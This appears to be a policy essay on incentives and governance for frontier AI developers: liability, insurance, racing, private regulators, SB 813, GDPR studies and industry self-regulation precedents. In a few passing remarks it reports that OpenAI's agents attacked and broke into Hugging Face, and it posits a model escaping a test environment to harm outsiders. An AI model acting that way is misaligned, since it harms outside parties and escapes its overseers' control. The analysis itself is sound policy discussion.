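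Insurers can reward safety before an accident happens. If an insurer expects a 1% chance of a $1 billion claim each year, it has to charge about $10 million a year to cover it. A developer that halves the chance could save $5 million a year. But insurers need a record of past losses to estimate such chances, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes. According to Ball, uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s. Vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers could not afford insurance or could not get it at all.

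People can already sue AI companies under tort law for wrongfully causing injuries or losses. Ball calls tort liability America's default way of governing frontier AI, but he doesn't think it works well for this purpose. Most cases end in settlement or dismissal, so few produce a precedent that developers could follow, and only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever can pay. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it was to blame.

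Employees see problems long before customers or insurers do. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and they can refuse to work on a model they think is unsafe, move to a rival or warn the public. But employees who own shares gain from a fast release, and confidentiality agreements may keep them quiet. A researcher who resigns over safety also leaves the decision to the people who stayed.

Companies may also behave well to avoid new laws. Suppose a voluntary testing programme costs $50 million and lowers by ten percentage points the chance of a law that would cost $1 billion. The expected saving is $100 million, twice the programme's cost. But rivals share the saving without paying, so each company would rather leave the programme to others. The threat of legislation also has to be believable. A moratorium on state laws would remove much of that threat, so people who favour both self-governance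 and a moratorium are weakening one of the incentives that self-governance depends on.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and one of its models has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. A safety measure would cut that chance to 0.5%. Society's expected gain is 0.005 × $5 trillion, or $25 billion. The company's expected gain is only 0.005 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, because it cannot lose more than it is worth and shareholders are generally not liable for a bankrupt company's debts. If the measure costs $10 billion, a company that cares only about its own value will refuse it, even though society would be $15 billion better off.

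In general:

Company's gain = cut in probability × (the harm or the company's value, whichever is smaller)

| Possible harm | Society's gain from the measure | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $50 trillion | $250 billion | $2.5 billion |

If a company is worth $500 billion, its interests match society's for damage up to that amount, at least if courts make it pay for all the harm it causes. Beyond that, it has no further financial reason to care how bad the disaster is, because lawsuits, lost customers and departing engineers together cannot take away more than the company's whole value.

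Compulsory insurance would help somewhat. If the law made the company buy $1 trillion of cover, and insurers could see and price the improvement in safety, the measure would save $5 billion in premiums as well as the company's own $2.5 billion. The total of $7.5 billion is still less than $10 billion. Insurers would also need to be able to pay a $1 trillion claim.

Executives may care about more than the value of their company. A catastrophe could kill them and their families, and some of them seem sincerely worried about it. This is a reason to expect more caution than the table implies, but relying on it makes public safety depend on who runs each company and whether investors let them spend money on safety.

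The measure's cost to society also depends on where the company's $10 billion cost comes from. If the company spends the money on tests and security, the cost to society is roughly the same. If the $10 billion is profit lost to a later release, the public also loses the use of the model in the meantime. Nordhaus estimates that creators keep about 2% of the value of their technology, so $10 billion of lost profit could mean $500 billion of lost value, far more than the $25 billion gain in safety. Rivals' models would make up for some of that loss, but the calculation still supports requirements for testing and security much better than it supports long delays.

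### The race between companies

Competition can make a company less careful than it would like to be. Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth $40 billion in profit. If both are careful or both rush, each gets half. If only one rushes, it takes $35 billion and leaves its rival $5 billion. Each company that rushes also costs both of them $5 billion in expected losses, because an accident would bring lawsuits and public anger on the whole industry. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

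| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets 0, B gets 30 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 30, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B is careful, A gets 30 by rushing and 20 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 10 by rushing and nothing by being careful. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They both rush and get 10 each, although they could have had 20 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the public, which would bear most of the damage from a large accident.

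Outside pressures could end the race if they were strong enough. Rushing alone wins a company $15 billion of business and costs it $5 billion in expected losses. If the expected loss were $20 billion, rushing would not pay, and both companies would be careful without any agreement. But a company worth $500 billion that sees a 1% chance of ruin has an expected loss of only $5 billion, as in the table. It would need to see a chance above 3% before caution became more profitable than rushing.

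Repetition can help self-governance work, because companies release one model after another and can punish a rival that rushes. Suppose each company promises to be careful until the other rushes, and to rush from then on. Breaking the promise gains a company $10 billion now and loses it $10 billion in every later round. This is not profitable if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. For ordinary products, another round is very likely. A company would consider it less likely if it believed that the next model could decide the race, leaving no later round in which to punish anyone. That could happen if AI that improves itself gave its developer a permanent lead.

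Verification makes such a promise easier to keep. If a company could rush for two rounds before its rival found out, the required chance of another round would rise from 50% to about 71%. Inspectors inside both companies would shorten that delay. In a single round, inspection alone changes nothing, because A would rather rush even if it knew B was being careful. Companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly. Ball argues that they need to share it through a trusted third party, and says that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has begun to fill this role.

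A binding rule changes the payoffs. With a $12 billion fine for rushing, a company that rushes alone gets $18 billion instead of $30 billion, and two companies that both rush lose $2 billion each instead of gaining $10 billion. Each company is then better off being careful, whatever the other does. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the fine has to be more than $20 billion to have the same effect.

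Companies could adopt the rule without a statute by signing a contract with the same penalty, if competition law allowed it, or by policing one another through an industry body, as nuclear and chemical companies have tried to do. None of these arrangements restrains a company that stays outside them, and an American law would not bind a developer in China. A promise to stop alone is even harder to keep, because the company gets nothing if its rival carries on. Such promises might well weaken under competition, and Anthropic has already changed its promise to pause.

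### Ball's private regulators

Ball wants private bodies to write and enforce the safety rules, under government supervision. Like many libertarians, he distrusts a central AI regulator. He fears that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens would lobby it to slow the technology down. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly, because the office that enforces export controls on AI chips is short of money despite bipartisan support.

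But Ball does not think punishing misuse is enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent the next 10,000. He calls it unjust to leave that whole burden to the police and the taxpayer.

His alternative works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private regulators that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
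2. Developers decide whether to join. A private regulator publishes safety standards, certifies the developers that meet them and audits each one every year.
3. A certified developer gets a safe harbour from tort claims over what other people do with its models. Someone whom a fraudster cheated with the help of a certified model could sue the fraudster but not the developer.
4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private regulator finds that it has broken the standards.
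5. The commission audits the private regulators and can cancel the licence of any that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring violations. Every developer that relied on that regulator then loses its protection.

The safe harbour does not cover harm from a company's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a test environment and commits wrongs against outsiders. OpenAI could therefore still have been sued over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

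Ball justifies the safe harbour by comparing AI with the telephone and electricity networks. If someone commits fraud by phone, the victim cannot sue the phone company. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for criminal use. Ball himself lists both safeguards among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. His better argument is that phone and electricity companies are heavily regulated, so they gave up some freedom in return for their protection.

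Giving certified companies some protection from lawsuits is good for the public only if the private regulators are strict. The threat of lawsuits already does too little to deter the largest harms, and this protection weakens it further. If certification doesn't make companies safer, people are less safe than they would be with no scheme. Ball offers a weaker version that limits the safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of damage. People could still sue over the worst cases, but companies would have less reason to join.

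#### Who checks the private regulator?

Under Ball's proposal, private regulators would be supervised by a commission made up of officials such as the director of NIST and outside experts appointed by Congress and the president. Its main job would be to judge whether a private regulator is competent and honest, which is easier than writing safety standards for AI. But it would still have to recognise a bad audit. If government lacks the money and knowledge to regulate AI, it may also struggle to supervise private regulators.

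Money could compromise the private regulators as well. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using credits that OpenAI paid for, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and the inquiry used $400,000 worth of computing. That does not show that METR softened its findings, but an investigator that relies on the company it investigates is in an awkward position. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they chose. Ball suggests making the private regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry. These rules would reduce employees' conflicts of interest, but the private regulators would still need to attract clients.

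Reputation might keep private regulators honest, as it is supposed to do for accountants. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's collapse after it approved the energy company Enron's false accounts as a sign that auditors have a lot to lose. Yet Andersen had just as much to lose when it approved the accounts, and its collapse came too late to protect Enron's investors.

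#### Would companies shop for a lenient one?

Ball expects them to be tempted, so his commission can remove legal protection from all of a bad regulator's clients at once. A careful company would then avoid a lax regulator, because another client's accident could expose the company to lawsuits.

The deterrent depends on how likely the commission is to act. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a company $100 million a year, and losing the safe harbour would cost it $2 billion. The company will choose the lenient regulator unless it sees at least a 5% chance each year that the commission will cancel the regulator's licence. That threshold would be higher if the company could quickly get a new certificate elsewhere. And since there are only a handful of frontier developers, most of them might use the same regulator. Cancelling its licence would then strip most of the industry of its protection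 at once, which the commission might be very reluctant to do. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to save it for serious misconduct.

The commission could instead assign a regulator to each company. That would largely stop the shopping, but it would also end the competition that Ball thinks will produce better and cheaper ways to regulate.

Joining is voluntary, so the scheme may also miss the companies that most need it. In the race between A and B, a safe harbour worth more than $10 billion to each company would make both of them careful, just as a fine would. If lawsuits over misuse turn out to be rare, the safe harbour will be worth much less, and a company in a hurry can ignore the scheme. Ball's proposal therefore depends on a serious threat of lawsuits, even though he thinks lawsuits are a bad way to govern AI.

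#### The idea in California

Legislators soon tried a version of the idea. California's SB 813 originally offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May 2025, the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The bill stalled in committee that month.

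Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill that finally passed in August 2026, and Governor Newsom signed it in September. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. By then, Illinois had gone further than Ball proposed. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the Illinois law requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which removes the problem of companies choosing not to join.

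Some libertarians were wary even of the voluntary version. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned legislators against setting expectations too early about what rules should exist and who certifies a company's good faith. From the other direction, Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. It cited a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior. Both warnings apply to Ball's plan because a certificate's value depends on the test behind it, and researchers still find it very hard to design AI tests that reliably measure what they want to measure.

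### Institutional reform and resilience

Making developers careful is only one way to reduce harm from AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that society should also become better at withstanding that harm. The paper sorts opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

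They reject two common views. One is that superintelligent AI will remove the bottlenecks. They attribute this view to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI capabilities. The other treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and tries to protect them from disruption. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

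Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials will still take years. They then ask how to make the trials faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. Like Andreessen, they want cures sooner, but they would reform regulators instead of keeping them away.

They favour a broad set of safety defences, of which alignment, making a model pursue the goals people intend, is only one. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so rules for a few developers could not prevent all misuse. They call resilience the most neglected defence. It might include repairing hospital software before attackers find the flaws, or having DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

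Such defences would also bring a company's interests closer to society's. Suppose resilience cut the possible damage in the earlier example from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, society's expected loss would fall from $50 billion to $10 billion. The company's safety measure would then be worth only $5 billion to society, so it would no longer justify its $10 billion cost. It would still be worth $2.5 billion to the company, giving the company half of society's incentive instead of a tenth.

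Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. If progress stays gradual, no single model will decide the race, and companies will have more reason to keep their promises to one another. The test results could soon be out of date, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

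The main weakness of their position is that the bottlenecks do not slow everyone equally. A hospital needs approval, training and new equipment before it can rely on AI, but a criminal needs none of these, and neither did the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Harm may therefore arrive faster than institutions can adapt to it. Resilience also costs money, and when a hospital repairs its software, it protects many people who do not pay for the work. Self-governing AI companies have little reason to pay for such work either, so most of the money would probably have to come from governments.

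## What earlier technology rules and other industries show

Opponents of AI regulation expect rules to drive away investment and new products. Supporters of self-governance expect companies to police themselves well enough without a statute. Much of the evidence on the first expectation comes from studies of Europe's privacy law and French labour law. Researchers have tested the second in the chemical, nuclear power and aircraft industries.

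### Investment after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to have a company correct or delete it. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, measured the regulation's effect on venture investment using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. For example, if monthly deals fell from 100 to 80 in Europe and rose from 100 to 110 in the United States, the estimated effect would be a loss of 30 deals, assuming that deal counts in both places would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

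*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarizes a study of deals from January 2014 to April 2019. The summary is by INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal in which the study appeared. After GDPR took effect, monthly deals for European ventures fell 26.1% relative to those for American ventures. The drop was 31% for ventures that depend heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The larger drop for data-heavy ventures is what we would expect if GDPR was the cause.

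The comparison may overstate Europe's loss because some money may have moved from Europe to America. If ten deals move, Europe loses ten and America gains ten, so the gap between them changes by 20. But Jia and colleagues got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, which suggests that such moves explain little of the drop. The bigger limitation is that the data end less than a year after the law took effect. The drop was largest in the first six months, and only some of it persisted through the next six.

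Uncertainty may have caused some of the damage. Jia told INFORMS that unclear compliance standards and differences between national enforcers may have put investors off. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) examined foreign investors and compared industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison. This fits the idea that investors avoid a law that is hard to judge from abroad, and it gives some support to executives who complain about 50 different state rulebooks.

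None of this predicts the effects of a law on frontier models, because GDPR covers almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, including very small ones, while a frontier law might cover fewer than ten developers. The 26% figure is more relevant to broad state laws on everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

### The apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%.

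This before-and-after study had no control group because GDPR applies to any developer with users in Europe. When the researchers looked for an unaffected group, they found that 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared within a year, while the share in six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7% to 50%. They concluded that GDPR had affected developers worldwide, but the same pattern would appear if something other than GDPR had caused the apps to disappear.

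Google is a good candidate. In a reply to the study, University of Oxford (2022) researchers pointed out that Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in ten years. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters.

Janßen and colleagues noticed that the missing apps had received few updates and had more often asked for sensitive data. They took both as signs that developers had given up on complying with GDPR. But Google's clear-out would have produced the same pattern, because Google was removing outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. So it is hard to say how many of the exits GDPR caused. The answer matters less than the number of exits suggests, because the apps that left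 had accounted for only 3.3% of usage.

The fall in launches is better evidence against the law, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. But the fall began before May 2018, perhaps because developers anticipated the law or because the app market was maturing. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch an app they had already built. The survey covered only developers who stayed in business, so it may understate the effect, but both shares are far smaller than the drop in launches.

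The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell too, by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps. That estimate assumes that GDPR caused the whole fall in launches and that the missing apps would have been about as good as the others. Even if the true loss is a third of that, it supports Thierer's point that the victims of caution are hard to see, because consumers don't know what they would have gained from apps that were never released.

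### French companies with 49 workers

A French company takes on many new duties when it reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used patents to track innovation at 182,347 companies between 1994 and 2007. Each company had 10 to 100 workers when it entered the data.

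Larger companies are generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with one drops suddenly just below 50 workers. Companies of that size might differ in some other way, so the economists also looked at what happened when a company's export markets grew. Companies usually patented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

The economists estimate that the duties work like a 2.6% tax on all of a company's profit once it crosses the line. Suppose a company makes €10,000 of profit per worker, and an invention would let it hire three more people:

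| Growth in workers | Extra profit before the tax | Extra tax | Extra profit after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 23 | €30,000 | €0 | €30,000 |
| 49 to 52 | €30,000 | €13,520 | €16,480 |
| 100 to 103 | €30,000 | €780 | €29,220 |

The company with 49 workers loses almost half the reward for inventing something. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the duties reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the data, so it is less certain than the dip in patents. The losses were confined to minor improvements. A company with an important invention expects to grow far past 50 workers, so the threshold hardly affects its decision.

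Exempting small companies, the usual answer to the compliance-cost argument, protects startups but also gives them a reason to stay small. Legislators can reduce that problem by phasing duties in gradually. A law with a threshold like SB 1047's $100 million could similarly lead a developer to limit spending on a model to $99 million. The leading developers are so far past any such threshold that it would barely change what they gain from their next model.

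### What the cost studies leave out

These economists all measured the economic costs of rules, but none put a value on the harm the rules prevented. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell from roughly 50% to 44%, partly continuing an earlier trend, but they acknowledge that they did not estimate what that privacy was worth. Aghion and colleagues did not count the injuries that health and safety committees prevented. A count of venture deals does not distinguish a company that sells people's location data from one that designs medicines.

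For frontier AI, this gap would be even harder to fill. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Over five years, the chance of avoiding one rises from about 90% to 95%. Most likely there would be no catastrophe with or without the rule, so an economist looking back would see its costs in the quarterly figures but no benefit, even if the rule was well worth having. The same difficulty makes bad rules hard to challenge, because their defenders can always say the rules prevented a disaster.

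### Chemical companies that policed themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had not expelled any member for falling short.

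King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their sectors. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, though the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The results show no sign that the programme reduced emissions, and some sign that it made things worse.

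The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully say that pollution had fallen since it joined. Only the comparison with non-members shows how little membership added. King and Lenox suggest that the programme gave poor performers a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell careful companies from careless ones.

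A later study that better accounted for which companies chose to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, found even worse results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

Over the same years, however, membership appears to have prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants by one estimate and about 0.7 by another. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If AI companies behave similarly, they will guard carefully against the theft of their models and do much less to prevent harm to other people.

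In 2005 the trade association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to hire outside certifiers. Its *Responsible Care Overview* cites these audits and tells readers not to "just take our word for it". But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

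These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes independent audits will fix self-governance. The most likely reason is that the programme's codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't limit their emissions, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if its paperwork was excellent. An audit that only checks whether an AI developer followed its own safety framework could have the same weakness.

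### Nuclear operators and their institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at any plant would destroy the industry. Every American operator belongs to INPO, which sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include engineers on loan from other companies' plants, who know what good operation looks like and are hard to fool.

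INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to all the chief executives together, so an executive whose plant does badly is embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion he cares about most. It keeps the grades from the public, which makes plant staff more willing to talk. The operators' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and charges less for well-graded plants. Federal law makes every operator help pay for a serious accident at anyone's reactor, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor.

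If embarrassment and insurance premiums fail to make a plant improve, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can step in. According to King and Lenox, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

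Nobody can test that judgement the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care, because there are no American operators outside INPO to compare with its members. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it deserves some of the credit. The system can also fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a football-sized hole that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed, where acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

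### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying that a design is safe. The company pays them, but they act on the agency's behalf. Flying became very safe under this arrangement, and American passenger airlines had no major crash between 2009 and 2025. But the arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

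In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know how it had changed. Investigators for a House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator in 2012, long enough to lose the aircraft. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about that test and did not tell the agency.

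Boeing was in a race like the one between companies A and B. Airbus had launched a more efficient rival to the 737 in 2010 and was taking orders from Boeing's customers. Boeing told airlines that existing 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if they needed it. Drawing attention to the plane's powerful new software would have made a training requirement more likely.

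The case is also a warning about relying on financial incentives. The crashes kept the MAX out of American service for 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Boeing was worth much more than that, so it had to bear the loss itself and had a strong financial reason to prevent the crashes. It still made the wrong decision, because people with deadlines underestimated the danger and those who understood it did not pass the information on. A frontier developer could make the same mistake even if it had to pay for all the harm it caused.

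The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it had come to depend on Boeing for the knowledge that would have given it reason to refuse. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the better self-regulation programmes have an outside threat to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. He and Lenox also thought INPO benefited from having few members and from regulation that limited competition between them. Boeing's case shows that the outside authority also has to understand the technology.

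| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | 737 MAX | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every company that could cause the harm takes part | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Companies gain little by rushing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Expert inspectors do not answer to the company they inspect | No | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Inspectors can measure safety | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Not reliably |
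| An outside authority can stop an unsafe company | Partly | Yes | Yes, but it knew too little | Partly |

The United States has so few leading AI developers that a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could easily bring them all together. It could not compel Chinese developers to join or control people who download a model and remove its safeguards. Nuclear operators never had the second problem because a reactor cannot be copied the way a model can.

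Competition is the largest difference between the nuclear and AI industries here. In INPO's early years, most American utilities had a local monopoly and prices set by state regulators, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to another utility. It could also share a safety improvement without helping a rival. An AI developer that delays a model by three months may lose business permanently, and its engineers would be reluctant to let a competitor's staff inspect its next model. Outside evaluators such as METR don't compete with developers, but they depend on them for access and sometimes for computing power.

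Nuclear operators also share the cost of one another's accidents. An accident at one AI company would affect the others only indirectly, through public anger and the threat of new laws. Congress could copy the nuclear arrangement and charge every frontier developer part of the bill for a catastrophe that any of them caused. If five companies each owed up to $20 billion, there would be up to $100 billion for the victims, and each company would have a strong reason to find out what the other four were doing. This would suit libertarians better than most safety laws, because the companies would work out the rules among themselves.

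Measurement may be harder to fix. An inspector at a power station can count unplanned shutdowns and check whether valves work, and engineers have decades of records showing which faults come before accidents. Even in the chemical industry, King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law requires plants to report their emissions. Tests of AI models are newer and much less reliable, and by the time anyone learns how one model fails, the company may have replaced it. Mandatory incident reports would help by giving inspectors a record to learn from.

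The NRC can shut a reactor, but Congress has not given any agency the power to block an AI model because it is unsafe. Officials have only indirect leverage, such as contracts and export permits. This is a problem for people who want self-governance in place of regulation, because INPO, the most successful of these examples, is backed by a federal licensing agency.

Thierer would reply that the same agency helped to stop America building reactors. Utilities ordered very few after the 1970s, although high interest rates, slower growth in demand and cheap gas were also major causes. Still, an AI agency that had to approve every model might become just as slow. Congress could reduce that risk by letting developers release models without permission and giving an agency power to halt any that fail a safety test.

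## What was asked for and what became law

Companies put many of their AI policy requests in writing, so public documents can show how many of those requests governments granted. In early 2025 the White House invited advice on a planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. These submissions are good evidence of what a company was willing to request openly, as statutes and orders are of what governments did, but none of these documents record what happened between the request and the decision.

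### What the companies requested

*a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarises the three main requests that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made in March 2025. The firm wanted the federal government to regulate a national market for AI models, while states police harmful conduct within their borders. It wanted lawmakers to punish harm rather than regulate model development. It also asked the government to set up a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give startups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools. As a precedent for the institute, the firm cited the federally funded supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois that produced an early web browser.

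OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share their models with the federal government in return for protection from state laws. It counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year. Google wanted one national approach to frontier models in place of state rules, and argued that developers often cannot see how customers use a model and should not be liable when customers misuse it. Meta mostly defended open models, which anyone can download and modify.

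All four companies also wanted the government to confirm that developers may train models on copyrighted material. They relied on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

Andreessen Horowitz later set out a nine-part programme in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The firm proposed public spending on worker training, research and infrastructure, and more use of AI by federal agencies. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services, and parents of older children would get controls over how their children use them. Prosecutors would get extra help, as Perault had proposed.

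The most relevant part of the programme divides power between Congress and the states. Congress would take the lead on model development, and states would keep their criminal and civil laws on harmful use, including lawsuits for injury. This is a narrower demand than the ten-year moratorium, but the programme proposes very little for Congress to enact on development once states stop regulating it. Developers of the more powerful base models would publish a short fact sheet that lists the model's developer, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages and kinds of input it handles, and its terms of use, but nothing about dangerous abilities.

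The programme suggests that a federal office study risks from AI models, including by testing whether they can help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks or evade human control. It does not mention any duty to submit a model or any power to stop a release. It also claims that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders both gain from it. They may not gain equally, though, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender such as a hospital has to repair all of them.

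### The repeal and the Action Plan

The first result came on 20 January, before any of the 2025 submissions, when Trump revoked Biden's order. This ended a requirement that developers report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous July. On 23 January, Trump ordered his advisers to write the Action Plan.

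The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, under the plan agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. The White House also asked the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's work. These measures were much weaker than the preemption that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Google had requested, and the plan included a promise not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

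The plan was more favorable to other requests. It encouraged open models, as Meta had hoped, and supported federal testing of frontier models for national security risks. It backed the National AI Research Resource, an existing scheme that gives researchers access to computing power, but did not create a National AI Competitiveness Institute. It left out copyright, although Trump said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book they learn from.

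### Three attempts to stop the states

House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium into Trump's tax bill in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except laws that made AI easier to deploy. Senators tied it to federal broadband money because the procedure that let them pass the bill with a simple majority allows only provisions about the budget.

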